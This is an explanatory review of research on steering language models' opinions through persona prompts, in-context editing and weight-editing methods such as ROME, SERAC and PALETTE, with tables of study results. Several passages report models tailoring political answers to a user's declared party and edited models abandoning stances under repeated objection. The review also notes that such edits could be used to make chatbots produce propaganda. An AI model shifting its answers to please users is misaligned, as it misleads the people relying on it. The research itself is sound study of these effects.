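| Retain | An unchanged answer on a nearby matter | Should the government raise the minimum wage? (the model's usual answer) |

The retain examples are the hardest to choose. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one edit where IKE answered the original question correctly but not a paraphrase of it. In another case, IKE got both wrong, probably because its retain examples were about languages while the edit was about a location. Choosing more closely related examples fixed both cases.

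Youssef and colleagues used CounterFact to measure how much the demonstrations contribute, comparing IKE with a prompt that only states the new fact. The scores below are percentages and, as in the earlier CounterFact tests, are based on comparing the probabilities of two answers.

| Model and prompt | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no edit | 7.5 | 9.8 | 89.4 |
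| Llama3-8B, new fact only | 100 | 89.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-8B, IKE | 100 | 99.3 | 84.4 |
| Llama3-8B, persuasion tokens | 100 | 99.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no edit | 13.8 | 18.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new fact only | 99.8 | 90.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, persuasion tokens | 100 | 99.6 | 84.0 |

Stating the fact was enough to make the model repeat it, but also badly disrupted answers about neighbouring subjects. The main effect of the demonstrations was to correct this. A persona prompt with an explicit opinion resembles the bare statement, since nothing in it shows which topics the opinion should leave unaffected. The comparison is only suggestive, because Youssef and colleagues tested facts, not opinions. IKE's locality can also be weak. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), IKE scored 99.6% on efficacy but 64.1%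 on locality with Llama-2-7B on zsRE.

IKE prompts are also long, at an average of 959 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B. Persuasion tokens compress them. Youssef and colleagues add new tokens that mark the beginning and end of an edit, then train the vectors that represent those tokens while the rest of the model stays fixed. Training minimises

L = KL(P_PT ‖ P_IKE)

where P_PT is the model's distribution over next words when it reads the fact between the new tokens, and P_IKE is its distribution when it reads the full IKE prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Further training terms cover paraphrases, neighbouring facts (where the target is the unedited model's answer), and prompts with other edits placed in between. The direct training on neighbours probably explains why persuasion tokens score higher on locality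 than the IKE prompts they imitate.

With ten new tokens on each side, the average prompt shrank to 58 tokens and the time per edit fell from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. Training took about 15.5 hours, so the time saved makes up for the training time only after about 398,000 queries. Once trained, the same tokens work for any fact. They work less well in prompts that contain many edits. When 100 other edits came between the target edit and the question, efficacy for Llama3-8B stayed at 100%, but locality fell from 90.2% to 74.8%.

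### How accurately do personas reproduce people's answers?

Much of the research on this question uses OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. To compare a model with a group, the team took the probability that the model gave each option and calculated

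alignment = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

averaged over the questions. N is the number of options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. For example, suppose a question has four options and a whole group answers "a great deal". A model that always picks "a fair amount", one step away, has an alignment of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, while a model that always picks "not at all" has an alignment of 0.

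The team then put 500 contentious questions to nine long-superseded models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using prompts that described 22 of the groups. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group in the prompt, but only modestly and by about the same amount for most groups, so the groups that a model represented poorly without a prompt remained behind the others. The scores count only the best of the three prompt wordings for each question, so they probably overstate what a single prompt could achieve.

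Part of the difficulty is that demographic facts do not predict most opinions well. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's answers personal details explain. Demographic details explained at most 10.6% of the variation in each of ten datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a post is toxic. Personal details explained 71.9% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, but those details also included attitudes and behaviour.

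Hu and Collier then gave models the same details about 600 survey respondents, along with a range of election-survey questions. The better the regression predicted an answer, the better the models did. Tulu-2-dpo-70b, one of the best, captured 81% of the variation that the regression explained. But on questions where the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models captured almost none of it. A stronger model could use the details better than a linear regression does, but it cannot recover differences between people that the details do not reflect.

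Newer models make better use of personal information but still get about half the answers wrong. Huang and colleagues predicted 30 people's OpinionQA answers, using over 700 test questions for most people. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Demographic facts | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| Three retrieved answers | 43.0 | 48.4 |
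| Both | 44.6 | 51.5 |

These figures understate the simulations' accuracy, because people do not always repeat their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that divided each simulation's accuracy by the real person's consistency over two weeks. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, the result was 0.74 with demographic facts alone, 0.83 with an interview, and 0.86 with an interview and survey answers.

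Personas are better at reproducing the spread of opinion in a population than at predicting who holds which view. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from information that a long-running Dutch household panel recorded before 2023, then tested them against the same people's later answers. On the panel's recurring surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no personal information, 50.7% when given 34 background facts, and 53.1% when given a written profile and relevant past answers. The distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one fell from 0.530 to 0.375 to 0.306 across these conditions, where 0 is a perfect match. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns. However, when the team sorted respondents into groups by their answers, the groups formed from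 personas agreed with those formed from real people no better than chance in nearly every setting.

Studies disagree about which questions suit personas. Jia and colleagues found personas most accurate on questions where people mostly agree. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) found them more useful on contested questions. They tested six Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 70 billion weights on four surveys from the United States and Germany. The models did better on questions with little disagreement when they had no persona, and on questions with a lot of disagreement when they had one.

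Much of this conflict probably comes from the different measures. A model that always gives the majority answer will match most individuals when most people agree, whether or not it uses the persona. Fröhling and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, and a model needs some information about how people differ to reproduce the distribution of a divided population. Their result is more relevant to opinion control, because a persona can change little where nearly everyone already gives the model's usual answer.

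*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared the answers of two open-weight chat models with more than 70,000 answers by Americans. Overall, personas did not clearly improve the match and often made it significantly worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, but personas caused large distortions for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

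Adding more information to a persona does not reliably improve accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that digital twins had an accuracy of 0.765 with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A larger study it cites also found almost no difference, with 0.746 for demographics and 0.748 for full personas. The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. On the same dataset of twins, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcript with a short description learned for each task, which raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano from 0.573 to 0.623. Fröhling and colleagues found that personas worked best when the five facts they included were chosen using simple correlations in the survey data rather than by the language model.

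### Stereotypes and other side effects

Stating an opinion in the prompt removes most of the guesswork, but the rest of the description can still interfere with that opinion. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested personas that combined a demographic trait with a view, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They called a persona incongruous if people with that trait were less likely to hold the view in Pew's data. Seven models from the Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5 families wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned view.

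The models expressed the assigned view 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas than for ordinary ones. The gap was wider on political topics, where they expressed it 92.5% of the time for ordinary combinations and 75.9% for incongruous ones. They sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion even when the prompt stated the opposite. Incongruous combinations are common in real life; according to the same paper, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

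The simplest remedy is to leave the demographic trait out of the prompt. When the prompt gave only the view, the models expressed it in 91.6% of statements on political topics, almost as often as when it also included a matching trait. A model's own multiple-choice answer correctly predicted which side of an issue it could argue more reliably only 51.5% of the time.

These models are outdated. The newer studies do not repeat this exact test, but they suggest that unusual people are still hard to simulate. Jia and colleagues found that personas were least accurate for respondents with rare patterns of answers, even with GPT-5.4, and the distortions that Taday Morocho and colleagues reported affected underrepresented groups most.

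Caricature can also mean too little variety. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even where the people it most resembled were divided. Its answers implied, for example, that 99% of people approved of Joe Biden. Liu, Diab and Fried found that models trained on human feedback were easier to steer but expressed a narrower range of views, with up to 58.2% less variety in meaning. In the 2026 work on digital twins, a few profile details predicted the twins' answers better than the real people's. A persona may therefore produce the wanted opinion but make it exaggerated or uniform.

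Personas can affect tasks that have nothing to do with opinions. In a 2025 study cited by Fröhling and colleagues, Luz de Araujo and others gave models personas before tasks with correct answers. Relevant expertise mostly changed performance in the expected direction, but irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, lowered it by up to 30 percentage points. This is evidence that a persona can disrupt how a model works through a problem, although a lower score does not show which step went wrong. A company that adds a persona to change one opinion would also need to check the model's performance on other tasks.

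### Context that nobody wrote as a persona

Information about the user can also shift a model's opinions, even if nobody asks the model to play a character. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" reduced that share to between 14% and 43%.

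A matching sentence from a "progressive Democrat" raised it only to between 85% and 93%. This shift was smaller partly because the models started near the Democratic end and had less room to move that way. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that the models already assumed a left-leaning questioner. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time for an unidentified user, 87% for the declared progressive and 19% for the declared conservative. These responses do not establish how the models arrived at their original answers. The added sentence is also ambiguous, since a model could take "as a conservative Republican" as a request to answer in that role.

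ChatGPT's memory offers a more natural test, because it draws on users' past conversations and nobody designs it to steer political answers. An audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton included 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used their accounts to ask ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being told whether memory was on.

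ChatGPT's answers vary even under identical settings, so the extension submitted each question twice under each memory setting. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This extra difference was statistically significant. The small movement towards the user's own party was also significant, but only at the 5% level.

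Memory therefore acted like a very weak persona prompt. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The preliminary analysis found no substantial differences in tone or sources. In an earlier version of the Algorithms+Elections Project's results, answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

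The effect is far smaller than the swings Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and scales, and many of the Princeton questions called for information rather than an opinion. A user's past chats may also contain little about their politics, while Törnberg and Schimmel's prompt named a party. The audit measured only what memory adds to other personal context, since the model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

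## How is an opinion written as an edit?

Most editing methods need a fact in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" fits this form because the tower has one location and a single word names it. An opinion fits less well because there is no single correct way to express it. A model can support a sugar tax by answering "yes", "it's worth trying" or "the health case is strong". Users also expect reasons, which do not fit into an object of one or two words. Editing an opinion therefore means choosing a subject and a target, which is the text the model should produce.

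### Choosing a subject and a target

Researchers have written opinions as edits in several ways. Cao and colleagues edited politicians' stances and identified each stance by the politician and the issue. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used an instruction that describes the desired attitude. Hwang and colleagues edited the ends of sentences about "I". *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a moral situation as the subject of the edit.

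| Study | Subject | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A politician | Donald Trump's opinion on higher taxes on the wealthy | Trump supports them |
| Mitchell and colleagues | None | "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative" | Any negative reply about bananas |
| Hwang and colleagues | "I" | "I usually feel more persuaded by" | "factual" |
| Huang and colleagues | A situation | "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" | Exaggerating one's own share |

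Some newer methods accept a whole passage as the target, so an edit could include an opinion together with its reasons. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes two approaches. One breaks the passage into subject-relation-object triples and edits each triple. The other, *AnyEdit* (2025), cuts the passage into blocks and edits them one after another. These methods grew out of work on facts, and one of their standard test sets consists of 1,000 passages of false information. Success on that test set shows that a model can learn a long answer, but it is harder for a model to defend a position against questions the editor did not foresee.

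Adding reasons to an edit can even make it worse. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, used AlphaEdit to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals the way nine particular experts had. They wanted to match other people's judgements rather than change the model's own opinion, but they also had to write a view as an edit. When the edits described only the expert's background, the share of exactly matching scores rose from 16.1% to 21.7% after one edit and peaked at 25.4% after six. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13.3 percentage points. Adding the experts' reasoning about sample proposals still left accuracy below the background-only level for seven of them.

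Lin and colleagues suggest that the explanations the experts gave after scoring the proposals may not match how they actually decided. When the experts rescored some proposals three months later, they repeated only 37.5% of their earlier scores, although the rest changed by just one point. The edits raised accuracy from 18.2% to 44.5% on technical validity, which an evaluator can largely judge from the proposal itself, but only from 1.2% to 6.6% on innovativeness.

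### ConvSent and SERAC

Mitchell and colleagues, who had earlier developed MEND, scored attitudes so that they didn't need a single correct answer. Their ConvSent dataset covers 15,989 topics. About 15,000 are names and other entities from zsRE, and the other 989 are phrases GPT-3 produced, such as "ghost hunting". For each topic, a chatbot with 3 billion weights wrote ten positive and ten negative opinions, and a separate classifier corrected the labels. The team then tried to edit BlenderBot-90M, a chatbot with 90 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

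An edit had to change the chatbot's attitude without making it lose the thread of the conversation, so the score multiplies two quantities:

z_sent = σ(l⁺ − l⁻)

z_topic = min(1, exp(l⁺ − l⁺_base))

Here l⁺ is the average log probability per token that the edited model gives to the prewritten replies with the wanted attitude, and l⁻ is the same average for the replies with the unwanted attitude. l⁺_base is the value of l⁺ before the edit. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

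A model that assigns equal probability to both kinds of reply, and is as likely as before to produce the wanted ones, scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An edit that changes the attitude but damages the text can score almost the same. For example, if l⁺ − l⁻ is 2, z_sent is 0.88. If the edit has also lowered l⁺ by 0.5, z_topic is 0.61, and the product is 0.53.

The table gives results for several edits made at once. Its last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's replies on other topics before and after the edits.

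| Method | Edit score | Change on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.494 | 2.149 |
| ENN | 0.502 | 3.546 |
| Instruction placed in the prompt | 0.506 | 0 |
| SERAC | 0.991 | 0 |

MEND and ENN (editable neural networks) both change weights. ENN prepares a model in advance so that a brief round of fine-tuning can edit it. Both editors scored no better than chance, but they did change the replies on other topics.

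SERAC does not change the original model's weights. It stores every instruction in a memory, and a small classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within each instruction's scope. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, SERAC sends the question and the matching instruction to a second model trained to follow such instructions. Otherwise, the original model answers. SERAC, the only method that clearly succeeded on ConvSent, is closer to in-context editing than to weight editing, because the second model receives the wanted opinion as part of its input.

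The prompt method in the third row used the same classifier but gave the instruction to the original chatbot, which had not been trained to follow it. The method's failure is therefore weak evidence against prompts today. The six models in the Swedish study, for example, usually argued whichever side the prompt favoured.

SERAC's perfect locality score also comes from an easy test, because the other topics were as unrelated to the edited one as bananas are to the ending of *Game of Thrones*. In a separate fact-checking test, the classifier correctly excluded 99.3% of unrelated claims but only 70.6% of closely related ones. A SERAC edit on sugar taxes would probably be harder to contain, because the classifier would have to exclude questions about closely related topics such as alcohol taxes.

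The score also doesn't measure the quality of the reasons. After an edit against bananas, one reply gave the reason that they were too sweet, and another that the system was allergic to them. An edit in favour of vaccines turned mostly hostile replies into mostly favourable ones, even though vaccines were not among the training topics. But one reply called vaccines "a good thing" and then added "i don't agree with them". Mitchell and colleagues warned that oppressive governments could use such edits to make companies' chatbots produce propaganda.

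### PALETTE and the word "I"

Hwang and colleagues' method, PALETTE, does change weights, using r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. The edits come from an online questionnaire based on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, which describes personality with four either-or dimensions, such as Thinking (deciding by logic) or Feeling (deciding by personal values and the effect on others).

For each trait, the team turned 12 questionnaire items into questions with two options and an unfinished answer. One question is whether emotionally resonating things or factual arguments are more persuasive, and the answer begins "I usually feel more persuaded by". To strengthen Thinking, the edit makes "factual" the next word. For another item, which contrasts numbers with people's stories, the target word is "numbers". The subject of the edit is usually "I" or "me", but one Feeling item has "facts" as the subject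 and "people" as the target, so not every edit concerns how the model describes itself.

This format reduces a broad disposition to a choice between two words. To test whether the change carried over to free text, Hwang and colleagues had the models reply to messages from a collection of emotional conversations. For each reply, GPT-4o split 100% between the two opposing traits. A Thinking score of 0.62 is therefore the average share GPT-4o gave to Thinking, not the proportion of replies in which the edit worked.

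The table shows the scores for Thinking and the averages over all eight traits. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 1.5 billion weights and Mistral-7B has 7 billion.

| Method | Qwen, Thinking | Qwen, average | Mistral, Thinking | Mistral, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.365 | 0.50 | 0.381 | 0.50 |
| The 12 items as examples in the prompt | 0.430 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Prompt describing the trait | 0.305 | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.72 |
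| Fine-tuning on 10,000 to 23,000 examples | 0.610 | 0.65 | 0.439 | 0.56 |
| PALETTE | 0.620 | 0.61 | 0.444 | 0.55 |
| PALETTE and prompt together | 0.665 | 0.71 | 0.591 | 0.75 |

PALETTE's edit compares best with prompting for the Thinking trait on Qwen. The prompt, which asked for logic and objectivity, made the replies less Thinking-like, while the edit raised the score by 0.255. Over all eight traits, however, the two methods were almost level on Qwen, and on Mistral the prompt scored higher than the edit for every trait. A likely reason is that the larger model follows instructions better. Combining the edit with the prompt gave the highest score for every trait on both models, although for Thinking on Mistral the edit added only 0.006 to the prompt's score.

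Editing compared more favourably with a prompt that gave the 12 items as examples. PALETTE used the same items, and its edit did better than the prompt on all eight traits. At least on this small model, writing the items into the weights had a stronger effect than putting them in the prompt.

None of these scores measures an opinion on a named issue. In one example, a user mentions relaxing in front of the television after a good day at work. The unedited Qwen begins its reply with "You're doing great!", while the version edited for Thinking begins with "You have an interesting perspective." The edit changed the model's tone, but the model might still answer a question about sugar taxes as it did before.

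### Twelve edits to one word

Repeated edits to the same subject can interfere with each other. If two edits had exactly the same key, ROME's second update would erase the first, because the formula sets the output for that key to the newest value. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that the first factual edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. When MEMIT makes several edits to the same subject at once, it has to map one key to several values, a problem that *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls key collision.

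PALETTE probably avoids the worst of this because its prompts put the question before "I". The question can then affect the key, so each item should have a slightly different key. Some blending may even help when all the edits push towards the same trait. On Qwen, an edit for both introversion and Thinking scored 0.665 and 0.652 on the two traits, compared with 0.636 and 0.620 for separate edits. Two unrelated opinions would be harder to combine, since a blend of their targets might express neither.

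Adding more items does not always help. The Thinking score rose from 0.515 with four items to 0.620 with 12, then fell to 0.601 with 16. The extraversion score fell from 0.524 with 12 items to 0.475 with 16, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to redundancy or instability.

A version of PALETTE that used MEMIT did even worse, with a Thinking score of 0.450, and it left two of the eight traits weaker than in the unedited Qwen. Hwang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT generalises too rigidly for personality, which people express in many different ways. Key collision could also contribute, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

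### What the robustness score rewards

Hwang and colleagues also claim that PALETTE makes a personality more robust, meaning less likely to swing when a prompt asks for the opposite trait. They measure this with

R = 1 / |p − 0.5|

where p is the trait's share under an opposing prompt. Suppose an editor has strengthened Thinking and a user then asks the model to show Feeling.

| Thinking share under a Feeling prompt | What has happened to the edited trait | R |
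|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It remains strong | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | It is only slightly ahead | 10 |
| 0.5 | Neither trait leads | No upper limit as p approaches 0.5 |
| 0.4 | It is slightly behind | 10 |
| 0.1 | The prompt has overridden it | 2.5 |

The score R is highest for a model midway between keeping the edited trait and giving it up. A model that keeps the trait almost completely scores as low as one that gives it up. R therefore measures neutrality under pressure, whereas someone editing an opinion would want persistence.

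On the dimension that contrasts Judging (a preference for structure) with Perceiving (a preference for spontaneity), the unedited Qwen scored 7.87 and the model edited with PALETTE scored 5.62. Hwang and colleagues treat the lower score as a sign of instability. But 5.62 corresponds to a share of either 0.68 or 0.32, so the edited model may have kept its trait or lost it.

A second test gives somewhat better evidence. When both models received the opposing prompt, GPT-4o judged the edited model to be the better example of the opposing trait in at most half of the comparisons on every dimension. The edit therefore seems to have limited the prompt's effect. However, a model that had drifted from its edited trait to neutral could also pass this test. For an opinion, it would be simpler to count how often the model still supports the sugar tax when prompted to oppose it.

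*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a more direct conflict between an edit and a prompt. The prompt called for an extraverted reply from Llama-3.1-8B, but the edit made the reply agreeable in one case and neurotic in another. This method shifts the model's hidden states while it runs and does not change its weights, so the result does not show that a weight edit would also override the prompt.

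### Could an edit to "I" affect only one topic?

PALETTE's edits are meant to affect everything the model says. Someone who wants to change the model's opinion on sugar taxes alone needs an edit that affects only that topic, and the shift rule for ROME suggests that "I" is a poor subject for such an edit.

Suppose the edit uses the key at "I" in the sentence "I think a tax on sugary drinks is". That key contains nothing about sugar or taxes, because those words come later. "I think the minimum wage is" produces an identical key at "I" if the same text precedes both sentences. The shift factor is then 1, so the edit changes the layer's output at "I" by the same amount for both topics. Later layers might still limit the effect on the minimum-wage answer.

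If the question comes first, as in PALETTE, the key can include information about the topic. But the keys for all topics would still come from the same word, so they seem likely to overlap somewhat.

The editor could instead use "a tax on sugary drinks" as the subject. That would tie the key more closely to the topic, which should reduce the risk of changing the model's opinions on other issues. But the phrase also appears in sentences about other people's views, so the edit might change what the model says about those too, for example by making it report that drinks companies support the tax.

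### Editing a model's own stance on an issue

Few studies have edited a model's own position on a single policy, but several recent ones have made similar edits. Huang and colleagues edited models' answers to moral dilemmas, including one in which a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. To give each edit a usable subject, they had GPT-4.1 reduce the scenario to a short phrase and repeat that phrase word for word in an open question. Some edits changed what the model said it would do in a situation, while others changed its moral verdict on an action, with the action as the edit's subject and the verdict as its object.

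The team tested nine open-weight models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. ROME and FT-M generally changed the target answers more reliably than an in-context edit, although that edit stated the new behaviour without worked examples. A single edit could also change how accurately a model answered moral questions about other situations. Standard benchmarks would probably miss this. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 62.2% to between 61.0% and 61.8% on general-knowledge questions, and by less than one point on a reasoning test.

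Political opinions spread similarly under fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion weights to lean right on one of six topics, such as crime or immigration, and the models' stances on the other topics changed too.

To find out why, the researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on every topic and compared the activity of individual neurons in the MLPs. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly between the two versions on all six topics, and another 0.65% did so on only some topics. When the researchers copied the activity of the first group from a right-leaning model into the original Llama-3.1-8B, its stances moved to the right on all topics. Copying the activity of the second group mainly affected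 its stance on the topic the right-leaning model was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the neurons that all six topics shared and repeated the fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average measure of how much opinions on other topics moved fell from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons gave 0.69. The paper describes the improvement as about 20%, which matches the absolute fall of 0.21. The fall is about a third of the starting value, so most of the spillover remained.

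This is the most relevant evidence on whether a change of stance can stay within one topic, but it has two important limits. Each topic was a broad field, so the experiment does not show whether changing a model's opinion on one immigration rule would leave its opinions on other immigration rules unchanged. The test prompts also asked for a response with a political leaning, without specifying which one, and the models' stances might have shifted less if a user had simply asked for their view.

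Broader values are hard to isolate too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* that pushing Llama-3-8B to value achievement also strengthened other values, such as power and stimulation. Their alternative, which adjusts a small set of neurons while the model is running, reduced this leakage and confined most of what remained to related values. But their measure counts only increases, so an edit that strengthened one value by weakening another would appear to have no leakage.

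## Does an edited model hold the new opinion or only repeat it?

A weight edit can make a model answer yes to "Should the government tax sugary drinks?" without changing much else about how it treats the subject. The edited model might still list the arguments against the tax when a user asks for reasons, or go back to its old answer when the user objects. Researchers can test whether the model's reasons fit the new opinion, whether the opinion affects related tasks, and whether the model keeps it after an objection, but these experiments can't settle whether the model believes anything.

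### Eight methods and 2,178 political stances

Cao and colleagues ran such checks on the documented stances of 261 American public figures. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and kept only stances that the models could already report correctly, so that each edit had to replace a stance the model knew.

They compared eight methods. ROME was the only locate-then-edit method. Four were forms of fine-tuning: FT-M, LoRA, AdaLoRA and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another). The other three, ActAdd, CAA and BiPO, leave the weights unchanged and add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs.

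The table shows the results for Llama. Scores without a percentage sign run from 0 to 2, and a 2 requires evidence that agrees with the stance. In the last two columns, the correct answer is the politician's real stance, so a high score means that the edit did not change the model's answer.

| Method | Edited question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, evidence first | Under challenge | Same politician, other issues | Same issue, other politicians |
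|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.04 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| ActAdd | 0.26 | 17.0% | 10.6% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| CAA | 0.25 | 52.2% | 14.1% | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 7.4% | 13.1% | 0.13 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 46.5% | 28.2% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 81.7% | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 60.6% | 1.0% | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
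| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 57.4% | 3.5% | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 94.5% | 33.0% | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

ROME and three of the fine-tuning methods scored about 1 on the edited question, where a 1 means the reply gave the new stance with missing or unsound evidence. Cao and colleagues give examples from an edit meant to make models describe Kamala Harris as a supporter of an "absolute right to gun ownership". The edited Llama's reply was a single sentence giving this stance. The edited Mistral's reply gave it too, but then called it "a bit misleading" because Harris advocates gun control, and cited a bill to ban assault weapons. Both replies score 1, but Mistral's is the clearer case of repetition because everything after its first sentence reflects the old stance.

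Every method that had done well in plain multiple choice did worse when the model had to write an analysis before answering. ROME fell from 94.5% to 33.0%, partly because the analysis also had to attribute its evidence to a source, so a model that chose the new stance but cited no source failed. The fine-tuned models may have done even worse because they had learned to produce a single sentence and skipped the analysis.

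ROME's high score under challenge, 0.91, is weak evidence that the model holds the new opinion, because the challenge was a single message and a model that gave the same sentence in reply to anything about that politician would also score close to 1. The results for other issues suggest that something like this happened. Replies about the politician's other positions averaged 0.08, and since a reply that gives the real stance scores at least 1, at most 8% of them were still right. The question names the politician before the issue, and by the shift rule an edit keyed to the name affects every issue that follows it. Replies about other politicians on the same issue scored higher, at 0.75, but at least a quarter of them no longer gave the real stance. The pattern was the same in Mistral after ROME edits, with scores of 0.07 for the same politician and 1.14 for the others.

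The edited Llama could supply the missing evidence for the new stance when the question asked for it, and its score rose from 0.99 to 1.91. It had to invent this evidence because the stance was false. The question asked for the answer before the evidence, so the model had already stated the new position when it gave its reasons. Justifying a stated position is easier than reaching it from the evidence, and the edited models were poor at reaching positions that way.

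Including evidence in the edit raised ROME's score on the edited question to 1.64, and the model then gave reasons without being asked. The score for answers about other politicians on the same issue also recovered, to 1.46. But these edits did not last through a conversation. In 200 test cases, a user asked for the politician's stance, objected to the answer, and then objected again in different words.

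| Model, edited with evidence | First answer | After one objection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ROME | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Llama, FT-M | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, ROME | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, FT-M | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

A score of 0.00 means that Llama backed down in essentially every case. Cao and colleagues suggest that this happened because the edits used single questions without objections and because language models tend to give way to insistent users. The test cannot separate these causes because it did not include an unedited model facing equally insistent objections to a true statement.

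The scores seem reliable. Members of the team rated 200 edits by hand and agreed with GPT-4.1 on all the plain edits and on about 96% of those with evidence, although they were checking their own study. ROME's result also hardly depended on the layer, staying between 0.99 and 1.01 at six of the seven layers tried. But the study covers only one edit at a time in models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and only attributed stances, where the new answer contradicts a public record.

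### Where the old answer comes from

Work on factual edits partly explains these relapses. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In their main example, they used ROME to make Llama3-8B-Instruct name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

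The tests used three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. The table shows how often Llama3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer when tested on facts from CounterFact. All four methods had 100% efficacy on the plain questions.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
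| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These percentages overstate how often an ordinary edit would fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that met their definition of superficial editing. They do show that an edited model can score perfectly on efficacy and still often revert to its original answer.

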